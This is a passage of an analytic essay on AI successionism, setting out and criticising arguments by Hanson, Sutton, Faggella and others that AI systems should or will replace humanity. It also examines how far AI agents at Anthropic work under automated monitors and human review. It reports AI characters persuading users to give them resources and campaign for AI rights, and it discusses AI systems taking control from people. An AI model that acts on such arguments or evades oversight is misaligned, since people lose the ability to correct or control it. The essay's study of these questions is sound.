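Hanson asks readers to imagine someone who wants to forbid anyone to leave Earth, arguing that because space is much bigger, people there would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks this is an obvious mistake. Once both groups exist, people on Earth may have reason to support their own side, but nobody lives in space today to be a rival, and future people in both places are equally our descendants. Hanson (2024) repeated the comparison in Reason magazine and ended his appeal on behalf of AI systems with the words "Let us indulge them."

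The comparison works less well for AI because of an exception Hanson himself makes. He allows, in brackets, that some hostility to settlers might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Nearly every parent is in that position with AI, since their descendants will be human and may have to compete with AI systems for jobs, land and influence. Parents' language and jokes may be somewhere in the training data, but that connects them to an AI system much more weakly than they are connected to their grandchildren.

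Another objection to Hanson concerns timing. If it is reasonable to take sides once both groups exist, it can be reasonable to plan for that earlier, especially if one side will by then be too strong to resist. People can still refuse to build a dangerous AI system, but they may have no say once it exists.

### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Many readers told Hanson that AI systems have no DNA and do not belong to our species, so calling them descendants is only a metaphor. He replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means the word literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. Anything that causes similar future things with similar tendencies has descendants in this sense. DNA is only one way to pass on those tendencies, and a person who influences how a stranger behaves gains a cultural descendant.

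Hanson accepts the odd consequences. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though friction soon ends the line. A computer virus is a descendant too, and a more valuable one if it can vary the copies it makes. A novel is also a descendant, and so are the novels it inspires.

Calling AI systems humanity's children doesn't by itself settle how people should treat them, because the word can also cover grandchildren, pebbles and computer viruses. The post that reprints Hanson's 2012 reply makes this objection on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, while noting that they might answer differently. People could call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus humanity's child, but they would not adopt the same policies towards weapons as towards children. Hanson therefore has to show that AI systems would resemble children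 in the respects that matter. If developers can control how closely their systems resemble children, he also has to explain why they should make the resemblance closer.

He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread widely. He thinks advanced AI systems will do well by these standards because they are already inheriting as much of our culture as they can.

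By including a criterion about harm, Hanson concedes a good deal to his critics. They object that AI systems may kill or dispossess our other descendants, and by his own standard such systems would be less worthy of indulgence. Calling AI systems "descendants" therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about what they would value and do. Someone could accept all of Hanson's definitions and still predict the opposite of what he does.

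He also seems to care about likeness more than his substitution test allows. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he says the arrival of emulations (copies of human brains running on computers) would undercut many fears of AI for people who, like him, see emulations as far more "human" than other AI. If it made no difference what our successors were like, these people would have no reason to find a human-like one more reassuring.

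### What evolution favours

Hanson tells his readers that fighting their descendants would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) attributes this passage to a basic confusion. The passage does have a problem, because genetic and cultural selection can favour opposite behaviours. A celibate priest with a large following may pass on his beliefs to thousands of people without having any children. The instinct that makes parents protect a baby comes mainly from genetic selection, which rewards them for helping children who carry their genes, so it does not follow that selection favours parents who feel the same about a machine that has learned from their books.

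Even if the evolutionary claim were correct, it would not establish what people ought to want. A sperm donor with fifty children he has never met has done very well by the standard of genetic selection, but most people would not call his life better than that of a man who raised two adopted daughters. People who use contraception or leave money to strangers do not usually think they are making a mistake. Several readers of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* similarly said that they care about particular people and about humanity, and that learning that the word "descendant" also covers AI gives them no reason to care about AI.

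Hanson's argument is stronger against people who fear AI only out of an instinct to defend their own line against outsiders. They should want to know whether AI systems really are outsiders. If most of what they hope to pass on is cultural, the instinct may be misplaced. The argument is no reply to people who simply don't want to be killed, or who want their children to have some say in how the world is run.

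### The charge of "othering"

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson also accuses intelligent people of making what he considers an elementary mistake because they are "othering" AI, or singling it out for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it is different. He says people do this when they expect a conflict and want to present a united front, but that in the last few centuries they have usually done better by trading with their enemies and drawing them into a shared society. In his view, most people now disapprove of othering even animals, but find it respectable to other AI.

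Hanson acknowledges what people may lose if they take his advice. AI systems might gradually gain more of the world's wealth, perhaps because they are more patient or productive. Those that manage businesses could also keep some of the gains when the owners, like the furniture maker's directors in year fifteen, can't check what they do. Humans might live comfortably but no longer be "at the center of running our civilization". Hanson's critics object to this even if AI systems earn their positions under the rules that now decide which humans run things, which he considers a double standard.

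The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the accusation in his essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He first argues that the best-known people who worry about AI are not simply prejudiced against machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects advanced AI to kill everyone, but he is generally happy to care about digital minds' welfare and does not mind that they run on silicon. Carlsmith then points out that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a great deal of power, his neighbours can try to control him without being bigots. Carlsmith adds that tolerance has always had limits, and that any ethical view has to explain why people may own a laptop but not a slave.

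So the charge holds only if AI systems are no more dangerous than future humans. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson defends this by arguing that AI systems will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. Carlsmith thinks the first claim needs more support. Hanson expects AI systems to think roughly as humans do because they have to fit into human jobs, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. But a system could do a human job without having human values, and laws may not protect humans once AI systems have most of the power to enforce or break them.

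A reader of Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson with a point the essay leaves out: people who "other" a group tend to imagine that all its members are on the same side. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and do not see themselves as one group. The reader argues that AI systems might also divide along other lines, with some of them siding with humans. Another reader answers that this is reassuring if many of those systems are aligned, but that if they are not, humans could lose just as much in a struggle between AI systems as in an attack by all of them together.

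### Value totalitarians

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow the development of more capable AI until researchers could build it with a stable and desirable set of goals. In his reply, Hanson calls people who want this "value totalitarians". He compares them to political totalitarians, who control institutions in detail to prevent political change and accept slower economic growth as a result. He says value totalitarians would control everything that affects values and hold back growth in capacity until they were sure of success.

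Hanson doubts that the plan could work. It requires that one of the first types of AI to become efficient have goals its designers can read and set directly. Either every team must also agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed must use them and then stop all the others. Hanson is wary of the concentration of power this would require. He also notes that people teach children values but are revolted by brainwashing that leaves a child unable to question them. Even so, he says that value totalitarianism deserves consideration as one possible response to conflict between generations.

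The name is unfair to Muehlhauser and Salamon, and the person who reprinted the reply admits that Hanson is deliberately describing their view in other terms. But the warning about power does not depend on the name. A team that could stop every other team from building AI would have more power than any government has ever had. A plan to protect human values could therefore lead to the concentration of power that worries Davidson.

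Carlsmith rejects the comparison between shaping an AI system's values and brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in following moral rules. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed and had no values for you to change. Similarly, developers who build an AI system that cares about people have not tampered with the mind of some other system they might have built.

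The post that includes Hanson's reply adds that developers can't avoid choosing what sort of being will exist. Suppose one method would produce an AI that is friendly to humans, and an easier method would produce an unfriendly one. If choosing the first method is a kind of brainwashing, so is choosing the second. Developers who take the easier method without looking at its results are still making that choice.

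Carlsmith's answer is convincing for beings that do not exist yet, but it applies to less of present practice than it seems to. Developers usually train a system, see how it behaves and then train it further to change that. If the system could have interests, the further training would look more like altering Sally than like creating Bill. This objection does not apply if AI systems have no interests, and in any case people also correct children who already exist without calling it brainwashing. Hanson's complaint would still become stronger if developers built systems that could object to being changed.

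### Whether the ancient Greeks should have fixed our values

Hanson's other reason for restraint is a version of the argument about permanently fixed values that Duvenaud disputed. His example is that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not control modern values.

Carlsmith thinks we are the wrong people to ask whether the ancient Greeks were right to leave our values alone. Almost anyone is glad that earlier generations did not replace them with someone who has different values. If humanity accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad nobody had stopped us, but their approval would not make the result any better for us. The better test is whether the Greeks would be glad they had left our values alone if they understood our world and thought about it carefully.

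Aristotle might pass that test. He believed that some people are slaves by nature, and if someone explained why this is false, he might agree that abolishing slavery was right. In that case, if he had made slavery permanent, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. But a pious Athenian might learn everything about modern life and still be appalled that nobody sacrifices to Athena. He would then have had a reason to determine our values in advance if he could.

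Hanson can't easily use Aristotle's case, because he attributes changes in values mainly to competition, chance and changing circumstances, and little to reason. On his view, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection. Carlsmith replies that people who follow the Greeks' example should then expect to be horrified by their own successors, and asks why that would be good. If human values would drift on their own until the future was worthless to us, we would have a reason to influence both our human descendants and AI more.

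This is a strong reply to anyone who cares how the future turns out, though Carlsmith thinks Hanson may exaggerate how horrified the Greeks would be. Carlsmith is also uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and he thinks Hanson has noticed something that AI alignment researchers should take seriously. He would try to prevent a future that people would find worthless even after reflection, but without making today's opinions permanent, so that moral progress remains possible. But people who disagree now may also disagree about what they would approve of after reflection, and whoever trains the most capable AI systems would have to choose an answer before the rest of humanity had finished reflecting.

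Hanson does not welcome every change in values. In a later interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, summarised in Faggella's *Robin Hanson*, he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. He expects a more adaptive successor to replace the present world order unless it changes course. He therefore judges successors partly by whether they can last, while Carlsmith asks whether we would have reason to be glad that they lasted.

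## The view that it would be good for AI to take humanity's place

Moravec and Hanson call AI systems our children, but that doesn't settle whether it would be good for them to replace us. Some people think it would, a view the AI researcher Andrew Critch named successionism. The term covers both people who look forward to humanity's replacement and people who merely find it acceptable.

People can hold either view without the other. A farmer may think it normal that his son has taken over the farm and still think the son is ruining it. Similarly, someone could see AI systems as one more generation and expect to hate what they do. Someone else might think AI minds would be very unlike children and still want them to inherit the universe because they would be wiser and happier than people. Hanson's claims about descendants therefore don't establish successionism, and refuting those claims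 wouldn't refute it.

### Control and experiential successionism

Control successionism is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a world without people could be as good as ours or better, because AI systems could replace humans as the beings whose experiences make the world good or bad. If AI systems that felt nothing ran every government and looked after ten billion contented people, humans would have lost control but would still be the ones whose experiences mattered.

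Control successionism has a mild form that many people could accept. An AI judge that nobody can bribe might be better than some human judges, and voters could still decide what the law should be. In the strong form, AI systems would also choose the goals. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, defends a version of this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written while the blogger was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. While Davidson would hand decisions to AI systems that serve people, Bentham's Bulldog prefers systems that work out what is right and do it, even where most people disagree.

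Supporters argue that AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid change. Moral mistakes could also become far more harmful. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether adding a person with a barely good life improves the world. Totalists count only the sum of everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose one civilisation has 1,000 billion minds with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 10 billion with a welfare of 50 each. A totalist prefers the larger civilisation, by 1,000 billion to 500 billion. A critical-level theorist with a threshold of 2 prefers the smaller one, by 480 billion to minus 1,000 billion.

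Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future not guided by any moral theory would be less than 1% as valuable as the best possible one. But the disagreement about population ethics also makes it dangerous to let AI systems choose the theory. If they chose totalism and were wrong, they might fill the galaxy with lives that make it worse, and people would be unable to stop them. Before handing over the choice, Bentham's Bulldog would require strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, a trial on less important decisions such as running a company, and perhaps a survey of philosophers on whether AI does philosophy better than they do.

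Such a survey might only measure how convincing the systems are. Kulveit (2025) warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He points out that some characters played by GPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though few people would want GPT-4o to run the future.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

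Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In July 2023 he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and he set out his argument again in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

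1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has enhanced. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument. The first step is weaker than it looks, because countries without a common government have sometimes agreed to stop making something, as nearly all of them did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and a country that gave up advanced AI might lose much more.

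Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. People try to postpone death even though it is inevitable. Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also asks people to take the point of view of the universe. Plants, animals and humans reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand themselves and design others. He ranks the arrival of such minds with the formation of stars, planets and life.

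Today's AI systems are a poor example of what he describes. Companies train them on huge amounts of data, and researchers cannot yet explain much of what the systems have learned. In that respect, making one is closer to raising a child than to designing a bridge. A great transition can also be a terrible one, as when an asteroid profoundly changed life on Earth but wiped out the dinosaurs.

Sutton said we can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers who should horrify us. Patel replied that the Nazis were human, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis however closely related they were. Sutton answered partly that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or governments. He also thinks the world is in a bad state, which makes him more open to change. Patel said that a Russian who wanted to be rid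 of the tsar would still have been wise to ask what would replace him.

Patel's argument is stronger. People who dislike their present situation have a reason to consider alternatives, but not to accept whichever one arrives. Sutton conceded that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. He also warned humans against feeling entitled to a good position forever just because they were here first. He thinks people should concentrate on their own lives and families, which they can control much better than the universe.

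Sutton has gone further elsewhere. In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, Sutton began by saying that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". Few of his critics would disagree with that remark, because they object to killing people and would object just as much if the victims had no DNA.

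Sutton's slides for an earlier talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, list "sharing power" as the hard problem, which suggests a world in which humans and AI systems live together. He thinks the dangers are overstated. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said at a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it.

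### Faggella's worthy successor

Sutton thinks a successor to humanity is inevitable and that humanity should accept it. Faggella, an AI market researcher who interviewed Hanson, wants to decide which successor would deserve to take humanity's place. In *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, an episode with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he describes his interview series as a search for "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

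In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and reported Faggella's case in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He compares consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it now, he says, but may not be its best carrier. He thinks people should let AI systems take over if they could spread consciousness much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that no human can imagine.

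Faggella considers a successor worthy only if it meets two conditions. It must be conscious, since otherwise it would bring consciousness to an end, and it must be able to spread and develop consciousness far beyond what humans can do. An unconscious system that built factories on every planet would not qualify, however intelligent it was. His position is therefore more demanding than one that welcomes any powerful AI, but it leaves open whether a worthy successor would let humans live.

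Some of his guests hold more limited views. The astronomer Martin Rees makes stepping aside depend on whether AIs are conscious, as his episode's title, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, indicates. Carlsmith would prefer humanity's successor to be a wiser civilisation that uses AI. People could help build that civilisation without giving up their place in it.

### The argument from impartiality

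Faggella's case relies on a principle with a long history in ethics, that a being's suffering matters whatever kind of being it is. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. How much a life matters depends on qualities of the mind that lives it, such as its capacity for joy, love and understanding, and not on what the mind is made of.
2. AI systems could have more of these qualities than humans.
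3. A future that belonged to such systems could therefore be better than one that belonged to humans.
4. People who resist that future only because they are human are showing favouritism to their own kind, much as racists do.

This favouritism is called speciesism. Samuel reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of it in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The remark is known mainly from other people's accounts, so Page's exact words and reasons are uncertain.

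The first premise is attractive because denying it leads to cruel conclusions. If a surgeon replaced a woman's damaged neurons with tiny devices that did the same work, and she still laughed at jokes and dreaded the dentist, it would be monstrous to say that her pain no longer mattered. But this example shows only that what she is made of does not by itself determine whether her pain matters. Her friends would also value her as a particular person and would not accept a happier stranger in her place.

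Claiming that AI systems should replace us also goes much further than claiming that they matter. A reader who replied to Kulveit and colleagues argued that the ability to feel may not separate humans from AI. He compared humanity to the aristocrats whose decline Duvenaud uses as a warning, but stressed that other people gained from that decline and that few now think it was bad. He concluded that humans and AI systems should live together and trade peacefully, even if humans had the smaller share of power, so his argument supports some loss of human control but not human extinction.

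The second premise is harder to assess because it is unclear what AI systems would have more of. Some technologists answer "complexity". But by one mathematical definition, the most complex string of digits of a given length is a random one, so by that standard a universe of pure noise would be best. If the answer is intelligence or happiness, nobody can define either well enough to be sure that a world with the most of it would include everything people care about.

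Critics of this view compare it to a man's offer to replace a forest with plastic trees that are greener and rustle more. The replacement would have more of every quality you told him you liked, but the forest would be gone. A defender of successionism replied that a plastic forest is simply a bad one. A better one might have trees the size of redwoods, walkways in the branches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and many people would be delighted to visit it. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing could improve on what exists, but it does not show that AI systems would produce the better forest rather than the plastic one. The defender also said that he would not want the better forest to replace every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable, which is equally a reason to keep humans.

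### Whether AI systems would feel anything

If AI systems have no experiences, replacing humanity with them would leave a universe in which nothing good or bad happens to anyone. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, and a chatbot's claim or denial that it is conscious is poor evidence. Chatbots learn from people who often describe their feelings, so they might talk about feelings whether or not they had any. Kulveit adds that users give more care and attention to AI characters that claim to be conscious, which helps those characters spread, while companies often instruct their systems to deny being conscious.

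A successionist can answer that the possible gain is worth the risk. Suppose a human future has a value of 1 and there is a 10% chance that AI systems are conscious. Their future would be worth 1,000 if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. Replacing humanity now would then have an expected value of 100, far more than the value of a human future.

But people could also wait to decide until they found out whether AI systems were conscious. The expected value would then be 100.9, because they would keep the human future in the nine cases out of ten where the systems were not conscious. Waiting is better as long as it loses less than about 0.9% of the future's value. If that value were spread evenly over a billion years, people could study the question for nearly nine million years.

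With the same figures, even a 1% chance that humanity destroys itself before building any successor would make immediate replacement seem better than waiting. That result depends heavily on the invented figure of 1,000. If a conscious AI future were worth 20 instead, replacing humanity now would have an expected value of 2 and waiting 2.9, so waiting would still be better even with a 30% risk of losing everything. The calculation also leaves out any wrong done to the people who are replaced.

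Uncertainty about AI consciousness also counts in favor of this view, because if AI systems are conscious and people treat them as tools, humans might cause enormous suffering by staying in charge. That possibility is a strong reason to study AI consciousness and to be careful about creating such systems in large numbers, but it does not require humanity to disappear.

### Favouring one's own kind

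Humans might be allowed to favour humanity in the way most people think a mother is allowed to favour her son. She can pay for his school rather than a cleverer stranger's without thinking he matters more to the universe, and most people would think something was wrong with her if she didn't favour him. Samuel makes the related point that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

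Successionists can reply that racists also say they favour their own. If partiality to one's race is wrong, partiality to one's species needs a better defence than the fact that people feel it. Samuel's point would also apply to a conscious AI system, since it would be valuable to itself.

Partiality does not excuse harming others. Racism harms people who already exist and have the same claims as anyone else, and a mother may not poison a cleverer child to get her son a place. Likewise, humans who enslaved or tormented conscious AI systems could not excuse it by saying that they preferred humans. But humans who decline to build their replacements take nothing from anyone, since those minds don't exist. The charge of favouritism is therefore much weaker against people who refuse to create a successor than against people who mistreat one.

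Another successionist reply is that if people may pursue their own goals without proving that those goals are best for the universe, then so may the engineers who want to build a successor, and so may the successor. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is no limit to how far people may favour their own goals. It fails against the ordinary view, on which a man may spend his money on his own family but may not burn down his neighbour's house for their benefit. An engineer who risks everyone's life for a goal of his own goes well beyond that limit.

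Some people who reject successionism still do not feel this attachment. One such reader felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of that time, and did not expect either to be closer to present values than the other. This position is consistent about the distant future, but it is less persuasive about a replacement that could happen within decades, because many of the people it would affect have already been born.

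People can favour humanity and still accept that it will change. Samuel points out that humans have always changed, and that farming even altered the shape of our jaws. Kulveit thinks people could still become much wiser, individually and together. A much wiser humanity might one day choose, after long thought, to hand over to AI, which he regards as very different from competition pushing people into it now.

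### Consent

Kulveit also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He thinks the living have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might have lived later, and that doing so would betray the ancestors who struggled to get humanity this far. The argument about ancestors is the weakest of these, since most of our ancestors would also have objected to religious freedom or contraception, and few people feel bound by those objections.

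Successionists usually answer the objection that humanity has not consented by saying that nobody asked earlier generations for permission either. But earlier generations were not killed or barred from having children to make room for the young. Lack of influence, which Sutton mentions, also doesn't justify replacing people, since someone with no say in their country's foreign policy has not agreed to be bombed.

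Some successionists imagine that people would agree to be replaced. They describe someone who comes to know an AI system so kind and wise that he would rather leave it as his heir than have children. If he understands his choice and nobody has manipulated him, he wrongs no one. But voluntary choices like this would probably not end humanity on their own. If nine people in ten chose AI heirs, the tenth could still have children, and those children might want children of their own. Humanity would be completely replaced only if the last families also agreed or someone overrode them.

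This is awkward for Sutton, who wants succession to be both inevitable and voluntary. If it will happen whatever people choose, it will be imposed on those who don't want it.

Bentham's Bulldog addresses consent more directly and argues that keeping humans in charge could deny a voice to far more beings. If 10 billion people shared the world with 990 billion conscious AI systems, humans would be 1% of the population, and a government they controlled would exclude the other 99%. Giving AI systems political rights would then extend the liberal tradition, although it would also end human control. The argument has force once such a population exists, but until then people are still deciding whether to create it. Giving AI systems votes also raises a problem that human voting does not, because whoever owns the most computers could win any election by running more copies.

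Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which human values would govern the region of space near Earth and AI systems would use the rest to create as much value as possible. Many people who reject replacement might accept this, since nobody would have to die. But they would have less power than the AI systems, and they would need some assurance that the AI systems would keep to the agreement.

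### How many people hold the view

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who hold this view. Samuel says that successionism is highly influential and no longer fringe. Faggella's symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AI systems trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit.

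She connects this group with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 to develop AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile.

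These facts are better evidence that influential people are interested in the view than that they agree with it. People can attend a symposium out of curiosity, and someone can want rapid progress in AI without wanting humans to die out. One exchange in Samuel's report suggests that the view is rare. When the former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

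More people seem to expect AI rule than to want it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man building AI at a large company who thinks people will end up permanently ruled by an AI system. He told her this was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. After three weeks of living in San Francisco, she had already found such thinking common there. By her account he is resigned to losing control, so grouping him with Faggella would be misleading.

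Leading figures at AI companies have also publicly rejected handing over control to AI. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic disavowed the idea, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no workable plan for keeping control, and expects they would end up handing it over anyway if they built superintelligence.

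The count also depends on how broadly successionism is defined. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term obscures a larger group who want to become posthuman themselves, by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Torres expects ordinary humans to die out in either case, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources. But this is a prediction, and many people who hope to live longer or think faster do not want the rest of humanity to disappear.

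Musk's view is hard to classify. In the story about Page, he defended humanity, but in October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans. The post is too short to settle what he meant.

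The writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, argues that even a few people who hold this view could matter if they build the most capable AI systems. Very few people have the skill to build such systems, so their personal beliefs may affect everyone. Sun also thinks it is hard to make progress on safety policy while prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control.

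### Why the view spreads

Kulveit's explanation begins with the discomfort of AI developers. Many of them know the arguments that advanced AI could end in disaster but work on it anyway, and they also want to think of themselves as good people. Even without a disaster, it is sad to imagine machines making human achievements irrelevant, and the idea clashes with a long experience of technology making life better.

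Successionism removes all of this discomfort, because if AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs, the developer is a hero on the right side of history and the future will be good. Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve a common tension tend to spread whether or not they are true. People build successionist ideas from existing beliefs and attitudes, such as guilt about the environment, opposition to racism and Moravec's picture of machines as children. AI systems may also spread these ideas, since they now talk with millions of people.

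He expects the tension to be strongest among the people closest to developing advanced AI. The guests at Faggella's symposium fit that prediction, but they fit other explanations equally well. People who work with AI every day might take its possible consciousness more seriously because they know more about it, or people who already admire machines might be more likely to choose to work on AI.

Kulveit's explanation of why successionism spreads would not refute it, even if the explanation were correct. If a student becomes a vegetarian to impress a girl, his motive does not affect whether the arguments about animal suffering are sound. Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he says that most of his essay is about why it spreads, and he puts his arguments against it in an appendix. One critic replied that it is bad form to analyse opponents' motives before answering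 their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit answered that he had somewhat similar concerns about how pessimism about AI spreads, and had notes for an essay on it.

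## How far decisions have passed to AI systems so far

People who welcome AI successors and people who fear them mostly agree that control will pass to AI, but how much has already passed is a question of fact. An AI system can do the work while people make the choices, as in the furniture maker's first year. It can make the choices while people can still overrule it, as in year six, or it can have the final say, as in year fifteen. Most published figures measure how much work AI does. A few measure how many choices it makes, and hardly any test whether people could still overrule it.

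### AI research at Anthropic

A model's test scores don't measure how much people delegate to it. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot measure how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, it published such evidence, an index of how much of its research and development Claude does.

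The index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use with nobody involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that it collaborated on or led more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5.

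Anthropic calculated these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. A model that overestimates its own contribution would inflate the index. "Leads" also suggests more than the definition supports. A researcher who asks Claude why a training run failed chose the question and can reject the answer. She is delegating if she reads the answer carefully, but if she approves everything unread, Claude is making the choice and she only has the right to object. Both cases get the same rating because the index measures how people and AI divide a task, not how often the supervisor changes the result.

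Anthropic also described how it supervises its AI agents, about 30,000 of which were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a monitoring system examines every action before it happens. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or over 21,000 in total. A second system checks activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

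So people at Anthropic have delegated most of the checking as well as most of the work. That may be the only practical way to watch 30,000 agents, but it makes the low rate of blocked actions hard to interpret. The agents may nearly always behave well, or the monitors may miss some kinds of misbehaviour, and staff who read 50 transcripts a week would have trouble telling which.

METR, an outside group, worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but calls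 that number very uncertain too.

Faster research doesn't by itself mean that people decide less, since the same researchers could double their output with better tools. Anthropic staff told METR that this is roughly what is happening, with AI mostly assisting them and seldom contributing on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR's report is useful outside support for the claim that people still direct the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

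Staff opinion is a much less reliable guide. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI. METR gives this estimate very little weight, because people answered quickly and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer may write code twelve times faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

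### Agents that wait for people

Two Anthropic economists and two outside researchers studied how AI changed jobs at the company, using internal data and 17 interviews. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' working hours exceeded people's for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every human hour. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to answer a question, give an instruction or approve a step. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 of them.

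AI agents at Anthropic have to wait for human approval, which is good evidence that people there still make many of the decisions. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck. The waiting also gives the company a reason to stop requiring approval.

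Suppose a program takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, review takes up four fifths of the remaining time. To go much faster, a software company must review less or let another AI system do the reviewing. It could be tempted to drop a reviewer for being slow even if she improves every program she reads, whereas the bank in the earlier example dropped its reviewer because she made its loans worse.

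Companies also need people who can review AI systems' work. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, though total technical hiring rose because the company was growing so fast. Anthropic can hire experienced engineers whom other firms have trained. If most firms hired this way, there would eventually be fewer engineers who could tell whether a system's work was good, which is how the furniture maker's directors lost their ability to judge.

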